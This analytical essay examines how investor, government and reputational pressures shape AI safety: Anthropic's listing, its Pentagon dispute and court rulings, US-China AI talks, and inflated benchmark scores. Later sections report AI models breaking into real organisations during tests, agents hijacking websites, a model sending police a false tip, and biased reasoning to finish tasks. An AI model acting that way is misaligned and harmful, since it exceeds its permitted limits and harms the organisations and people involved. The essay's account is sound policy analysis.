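Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, and its directors could cite that purpose to legally defend a costly delay to a release. But the law doesn't specify how much weight they must give that purpose against shareholders' returns, so they could probably defend an early release as well.

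Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders on ordinary matters, but they can sell their shares. If the share price falls, the company can raise less by selling more shares, and the shares its staff hold are worth less. Anthropic will probably need more outside money. Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to bring in more cash than it spends over a full year until 2030, according to Mint, and Amodei has said he would like to borrow.

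Regular financial results also let everyone see when growth slows. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 47%. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective investors thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion.

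No one has shown that a safety delay caused that slowdown. thezvi mainly blames models that customers liked less than those of rivals. Investors were also becoming nervous about AI in general, so the briefing may not explain the whole fall. Still, growth of 47% in three months, which most companies would celebrate, seems to have disappointed people. A safety delay that made a new model miss a quarter could produce similar figures, and investors looking only at revenue couldn't easily tell a careful company from one that was falling behind.

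According to Dagens PS, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Yet two months later, investors paid more than the expected price for shares in Amodei's company. Perhaps they believed that any slowdown would be mild or would apply to every company equally.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI faces many of the same pressures, though it hasn't listed its shares. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it wouldn't go ahead because of growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Concerns that AI companies were overvalued may also have made it a poor time to sell. The Paypers reports that OpenAI could list as early as 2027.

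The Paypers reports that OpenAI sought new funding from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, with growth speeding up after the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI declined to comment. If the account is right, OpenAI used a new model's commercial success to raise money, which gives it a reason to release the next one on schedule.

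OpenAI has also committed to very large spending. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put OpenAI's planned cloud spending at $1.4 trillion and reported that the company expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue. Those forecasts are now old, and OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since, but they show that the company planned to depend on outside money for years. Even so, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in safety tests, so its need for capital didn't decide every release.

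Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so neither needs income from its next AI model to pay its bills. If a safety committee at either company asked for another month, the finance director would have a weaker case against the delay than Calder's did.

Google is under commercial pressure despite its advertising profits, because people may put their questions to a rival's chatbot instead of its search engine. Profits that let a company absorb a delay also let it absorb the losses from a careless product, and an AI division that doesn't depend on its customers for money has less to fear when they are unhappy.

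Google can also pressure companies that do need the revenue. When its Gemini 3 model impressed users in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT faster. Google supplies computing capacity to Anthropic and owns around 13% of its shares, so it profits when this competitor grows.

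### Safety as something customers buy

There is a serious case that commercial incentives help safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. A bank, for example, won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. If Amodei is right, developers that spend more on making models controllable will win customers from rivals that neglect this work.

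Anthropic made the same argument to investors, writing in the September draft that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Its sales are consistent with this, and talking about safety since its founding has not driven businesses away. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

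Anthropic's sales figures don't show that customers chose its models for their safety. Many customers pay for help with computer programming, and they may have thought that Anthropic's models were better at it. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to compare models of similar ability and price that differ in safety. Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, even though it had an incentive to tell investors that the money was well spent.

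A developer can lose sales after an incident. The Los Angeles Times reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts. They could leave quickly if a model damaged their systems, or if a rival released a better model while Anthropic was still testing, so customers' freedom to switch gives developers a reason to be both careful and fast.

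One company's accident can also hurt its rivals, even careful ones. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict regulation, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives developers a reason to care about each other's safety and to support common standards. But a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

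The argument that safety is profitable is strongest for harms that customers notice, such as deleted files, leaked data or the bad legal advice in Tsoy's model. Preventing these harms can benefit other people too, because training that stops a model from ignoring its user may also make it less likely to escape human control.

The commercial incentive for safety is weaker when the model does exactly what a paying customer wants. Anthropic's prospectus describes a case from September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The group had no complaint about the tool's reliability, and the targeted organisations had no say in its design. Blocking such attacks also has a commercial cost, because the safeguards can obstruct security experts whose legitimate work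 looks similar.

Insurance may not cover the worst damage AI could do to people who aren't customers. Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the entire insurance industry could pay for. The company is worth more than a trillion dollars and its founders together own about 10% of it, so both have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. But the company can't lose more than it owns, however large the damage.

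## How do state interests pull for and against safety?

Governments have reason to worry about damage that a company and its insurers couldn't pay for, because their citizens would suffer it. But most governments also want their own developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, and some buy AI for their armed forces. Companies know this, so they have reason to present what they want from a government as something the country needs.

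### Governments that want speed

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, describes AI as a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win, and its first recommendations are about removing regulation. It also calls for research into controlling AI systems, tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. But it doesn't require any developer to delay a dangerous model.

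In September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump wasn't telling developers to skip tests, but his remarks suggest that the government won't make rivals wait, so a company that delays a model should expect to do so alone.

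Britain and the United States both renamed their state AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was already testing models for the gravest of these risks, so its work changed less than the new name might suggest.

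The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. It still tests models for dangerous abilities, but the Commerce Department also asked it to assess foreign rivals' systems and to resist what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies. The centre therefore has to look for faults in American models while defending their makers' interests abroad.

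The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards weren't ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses. The delay matters less for frontier developers than for companies that sell hiring software. A separate part of the act, which began to apply in August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks.

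China's government said in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and public services to use the technology. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow state rules, including security assessments for services that could influence public opinion and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers may therefore face more official checks before a release than American ones, but the checks serve censorship as well as safety, and training a model to refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square does not necessarily stop it from helping someone attack a power station.

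### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can put more pressure on a developer when it is also a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the best-known case and relies mostly on undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for military customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which AI selects and kills people without a human decision. The contract set out these limits, but Anthropic couldn't see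 how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law didn't account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

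The argument about weapons depends on a judgement about what a model can safely do, and developers have promised to make such judgements. The argument about surveillance is also partly about reliability, since Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also depends on a view of what a democratic government should be allowed to do, and companies have a weaker claim to decide that.

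Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, whereas forcing the company to supply it implies that the military cannot do without it.

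Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed, and had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" as part of it. Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater", though he was describing a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss. Some OpenAI and Google employees later supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

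Losing its Pentagon contract would have cost Anthropic little. The contract was worth $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $50 million every six months, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealing with contractors was far more serious. Anthropic told the court that it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars.

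### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the laws define the term differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
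| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
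| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin didn't believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for sensitive work. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its criticism.

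The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon's worry that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break its terms.

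The California ruling makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals it describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, probably the same case, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to the ruling, an Anthropic executive had raised a question about Claude's use in the military operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

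The courts also seem to disagree about what Anthropic can do, but their statements can both be true. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already installed. Anthropic could still build a restriction into its next model, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it would have a chance to notice the restriction.

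An elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and a commander needs to know that a system will work. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department. In court, government lawyers gave up that broader ban and said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

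The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government had appealed in April against an earlier temporary order, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026).

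If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it could affect other developers. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and under the ruling a restriction can count as manipulation even if the developer's motives are good. The Pentagon would still need a reasonable national security concern. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

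The dispute also gives developers a reason to say less about danger. A think tank aligned with Trump has cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier AI in urging the court to reject the company's request (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic has argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In its prospectus, it warned investors that even if it wins, the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

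### Companies that invoke the national interest

Before writing the Action Plan, the White House asked the public what it should contain. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied the 10,068 replies. They read 45 closely, including 16 from large technology companies. They then discarded 485 that had no useful policy content and used a language model to sort the rest by outlook.

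The companies mostly wanted American leadership, national security, innovation and little regulation. Frontier laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be "accelerationists", who treat regulation as an obstacle to progress. Older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Few companies put safety first, but Anthropic did. Civil society groups cared more about preventing harm and protecting civil liberties.

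These replies are weak evidence of what companies believe, because the White House wanted a plan for removing barriers to American leadership and anyone hoping to influence it had reason to use that language. The sorting method also partly assumes a link between national rivalry and opposition to regulation, since the researchers told the language model that "compete with China" was a typical accelerationist phrase. Their close reading of the 45 replies is better evidence, though it depends on their own judgement.

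OpenAI's reply shows how a company can use the national interest argument. It asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that America would in effect lose the AI race if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones didn't. That may be true, but the policy would also save OpenAI a lot of money on licences and lawsuits.

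Anthropic's reply asked for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes such chips, has argued that selling them abroad protects American leadership by keeping other countries dependent on American technology. The two companies appeal to the same national goal to support opposite policies, and each policy suits the business of the company recommending it. Either company could still be right, but someone has to check its argument without assuming that it is acting out of patriotism.

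### Does the careful country have to lead?

The best argument for racing is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country well ahead of its rivals could spend months making a dangerous system safe, while countries in a close race could not. The 2013 race model supports this, because its leader takes more care when its lead is larger. It may also matter who wins even if every system works as intended. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and says it wants to help free societies prevent this.

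Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already described the danger of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, by making governments more fearful and less willing to cooperate on safety. Such talk can also help create a race if each government hurries because it thinks the others are hurrying. They also worried that victory could concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands.

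*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is also a reason not to race. People who want to race often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if rivals believe this too, they have reason to attack before they lose, and even the winner would find such a powerful system hard to control. The paper concludes that both countries would do better if both held back. For Calder, by contrast, launching was the better choice even if its rival waited. If the paper is right, a country would prefer to wait as long as it could be confident that the other was waiting too, so reliable ways to check could be enough for both to hold back.

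That conclusion depends on governments taking the danger seriously. A president who expects superintelligence to be "almost completely good", as Trump described it in November, may still prefer to win the race.

Even if national leadership is important, it rarely justifies skipping a particular test. Suppose Calder is an American company six months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and it delays Wren by a month to run a test. The American lead shrinks by a full month only if every other American company is at least a month behind Calder. Calder can also keep working on its next model during the delay, and can let the government use Wren before the public does. The national argument is stronger against slowing the whole American industry, because then no other American company would make up for the delay.

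### Are America and China racing for the same thing?

American developers say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and the Trump administration has adopted the word as its preferred name for AI. China's official plans focus more on using AI throughout the economy. Xi Jinping, China's president, has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own systems. In July 2026 he said that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran. These statements also serve China's interests, since a country with less access to advanced chips gains when others share their technology.

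Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which challenges the belief that China is in an all-out race with America to build superintelligence. Some evidence supports that belief. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it wants to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going on to build superintelligence. But these companies' ambitions don't prove that the Chinese state is pursuing the same goal, just as OpenAI's plans don't prove what the Pentagon intends.

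The United States and China clearly compete over chips, customers and military uses of AI. The public evidence that China's government is racing for superintelligence is much weaker, although it might keep such a programme secret. A country competing instead to get AI into factories and hospitals gains from systems that people can rely on, and it can't win everything at once. If American officials mistake that contest for a race to superintelligence, they may accept safety risks to beat a rival with a different goal.

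### When governments want caution

State testing can find dangers that customers wouldn't notice. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had invited the tests and could have declined them.

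The centre's other work shows how national rivalry affects testing. In the same month, it reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than leading American ones, and the Commerce Secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, and they are useful to anyone choosing a model. But a government that wants to sell American AI has more reason to publicise a Chinese model's faults than an American one's.

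Governments also want early warning of dangerous abilities. Anthropic briefed American officials on its Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and first offered it for defending computer systems against attack. A restricted release like this can suit both a security agency and a safety team.

The United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidents, particularly any in which one country might mistake the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents, and that he expected the two to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

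Two days before the leaders met again, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel requires little of either country, because neither has to slow down to use it. It will work only if governments learn about incidents in time, which depends on developers' staff noticing them and reporting them honestly.

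Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The countries remained divided over American limits on chip sales (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

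If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump accepted a principle close to one of the two limits that Anthropic had refused to lift nine months earlier. The Pentagon could reply that its dispute with Anthropic was about who sets the limit, and that an agreement between presidents leaves the decision with governments. But a government can relax a limit when it becomes inconvenient, and neither Bessent nor China's news agency described any way for either country to check the other's compliance.

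## How does the wish to be first and well regarded distort safety work?

Governments rely on AI developers' staff to notice and report incidents. These staff work in a field that rewards discoveries and high scores, and their employers would rather be known for their successes than their accidents.

### Credit for finishing first

Calder's lead researcher wanted Wren released on time partly because a rival group was about to publish something similar. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how losing such a race affects researchers. They studied structural biology, where researchers deposit the shapes of proteins in a public database, so Hill and Stein could work out which teams were racing and which won. The losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish their results, 18% less likely to get them into a top-ten journal, and received about 20% fewer citations.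 Most of the structural biologists they surveyed overestimated the harm from losing.

Second place was therefore worth quite a lot. But these researchers overestimated the penalty for coming second, which gives them reason to hurry more than their careers require.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied how rushing affects scientific work, using a database of protein structures that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished those structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

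Neither study covers AI, where there is rarely such a clear measure of whether someone rushed. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading AI conferences and found that 15% connected the work to a need in society and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The numbers would probably be better now, because the newest papers were from 2019 and one of the conferences, NeurIPS, began asking authors about social impact in 2020.

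Safety testers can also struggle to get credit for useful work. If a tester spends three months attacking a model and finds nothing wrong, the result is useful but hard to publish. If she delays a launch over something that turns out to be minor, as the head of Calder's review team did, her colleagues remember it. If she prevents an accident, nobody can be sure that it would have happened otherwise.

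### The best of many scores

Developers want to top public rankings, and one of the best known is Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site based on a sample of these contests, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and didn't have to publish the results. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and called this a conservative estimate because it left out the site's specialised rankings for images and code.

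Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a typical error of 10 points in either direction because the number of votes is limited. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. The average inflation falls to about 10 points with four versions and to zero with one.

The site's operators replied that versions do differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is often a better model. That is a fair objection, and new votes after release should also correct a lucky score over time. But new votes can't correct the score if the company releases a different model. Meta's Llama 4 entry, which reached second place, was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. The operators said Meta hadn't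 interpreted their policy as they expected, and they revised the policy.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same site, so they had an interest in the subject too. Cohere itself submitted four private versions during the study period, which it had never done before.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which has little to do with safety, but a developer could choose among safety results in the same way. Calder's testers got past Wren's safeguards in 6 of 40 attempts. If they ran the same test five times and published only the best result, they could expect to report three or four failures without improving the safeguards. Readers would need to know how many tests Calder ran, as well as the score.

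### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested how common this is. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, a standard test for some aspect of safety. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

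Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and similar for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and announce that its safety scores had risen. The paper calls this safetywashing. But more capable models tended to look more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, so a developer can't count on every score improving.

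A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. People benefit when a model stops repeating misconceptions, whatever the reason. But a developer that was going to build a more capable model anyway deserves little extra credit for the improvement, and the benchmark is little help in measuring dangers that greater capability doesn't fix.

Developers have since begun to test how models behave during long tasks, where a more capable model is not necessarily safer. In September 2026, Anthropic gave several models a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by attacking something off limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A general test of knowledge would probably not reveal that difference. But Anthropic designed the exercise after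 its models had broken into real organisations, and admitted that its tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this serious.

### Why it costs more to report alone

A developer that reports an accident damages its own reputation, while rivals that stay silent about similar accidents protect theirs. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, because if every developer reported its accidents, all of them could learn from the reports and the public could compare their records.

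A developer can stay silent about accidents without looking suspicious when customers can't tell whether it has had none or is hiding them. If customers knew that every developer had accidents, they would in theory assume the worst about one that never reported any, and it would have to speak up.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, and found three incidents. Anthropic then checked some transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth. It went on to search about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and might appear safer than Anthropic.

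Candour can also bring bad press. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing that for eleven months its bioweapon filters had not covered some of its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. The Next Web was right to cover the lapse, but outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it if Anthropic had left it out.

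### Who spoke first in 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 involved both silence and disclosure. On 16 July, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it during a test, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Anthropic then began a search and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them, so the company could probably have kept quiet.

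OpenAI's announcement made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own accident, since Anthropic would no longer be the only developer admitting to one, as some security experts suggested at the time. This fits a collective action problem, but it isn't the only explanation, because OpenAI's accident also gave Anthropic a good reason to look for accidents of its own.

When an AI developer admits that its model broke into a real company, the admission can also work as an advertisement, because it shows customers and investors how capable the model is. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warned that companies which use such incidents for marketing and fundraising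 "are playing with fire", because prosecutors may take an interest.

OpenAI was less open about another case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other websites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Avin and colleagues' argument predicts this behavior, though a company may also wait to finish investigating or to protect a victim.

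Some delays in reporting have more to do with a company not noticing a problem. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told them in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The White House said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay came before the company knew. Reputation may still matter, since a company that gains nothing from finding its own accidents has less reason to pay to look for them.

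On the day Anthropic published the case, American officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the people affected. A rule like this reduces the penalty for honesty, because companies that don't notify people would be breaking it. It doesn't help with accidents that nobody has noticed.

### What Anthropic told Congress

Companies also choose how to explain an accident. In Anthropic's first three cases, Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, had given Claude a simulated system to break into. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but someone had set up the test incorrectly, so Claude did have access. Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks.

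| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about the cause |
|---|---|
| 30 July, first report | The incidents were closer to operational failures. Claude appeared to think its real targets were part of the simulation. |
| 24 August, reply to Congress | Mythos 5 saw that its action would be a real attack if the environment was real, then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. |
| 31 August, public update | Security had failed, but the models had also reasoned in a biased way and been willing to do harm to finish a task. |
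| 9 September, fuller assessment | The first report had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. |

The difference matters because an operational failure is easy to repair and was partly Irregular's responsibility, while misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer doesn't intend) is a fault in the product Anthropic sells.

Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress questioned the first explanation in a letter on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour, and they asked whether the company had any evidence besides the transcripts. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named the two alignment problems and said the company was still investigating.

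The most disputed sentence comes from a letter to Congress in which, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin, whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces, added that Anthropic "later walked back" the letter. According to thezvi, Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

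The sentence is defensible if read very literally. Anthropic's September assessment also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. But it called their biased reasoning and recklessness forms of misalignment, and a member of Congress who read only the letter could easily have concluded that the models themselves were fine.

Calvin doesn't specify in his list which letter he meant. If he meant the 24 August reply, Anthropic wrote it a week before publicly naming the alignment problems and may not have finished its analysis. If he meant a later letter, Anthropic gave Congress a more reassuring account than the one it had already published, which would be much harder to excuse.

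Anthropic says it relied on a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is plausible, and outsiders should want companies to report before they understand everything. But it could have reported the break-ins without saying what Claude believed. The early mistake also happened to favour the company, which is a reason to ask someone else to check the analysis. It doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, since people readily accept explanations that make their own work look better.

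### Critics who need the company's help

The people best able to check a developer often need something from it. Academics may need its money or computing power, and evaluators need access to models that aren't public. An evaluator may worry that a harsh report will lead the developer to choose someone else next time. Even without a threat, this worry can affect which questions the evaluator asks or how strongly it words its findings.

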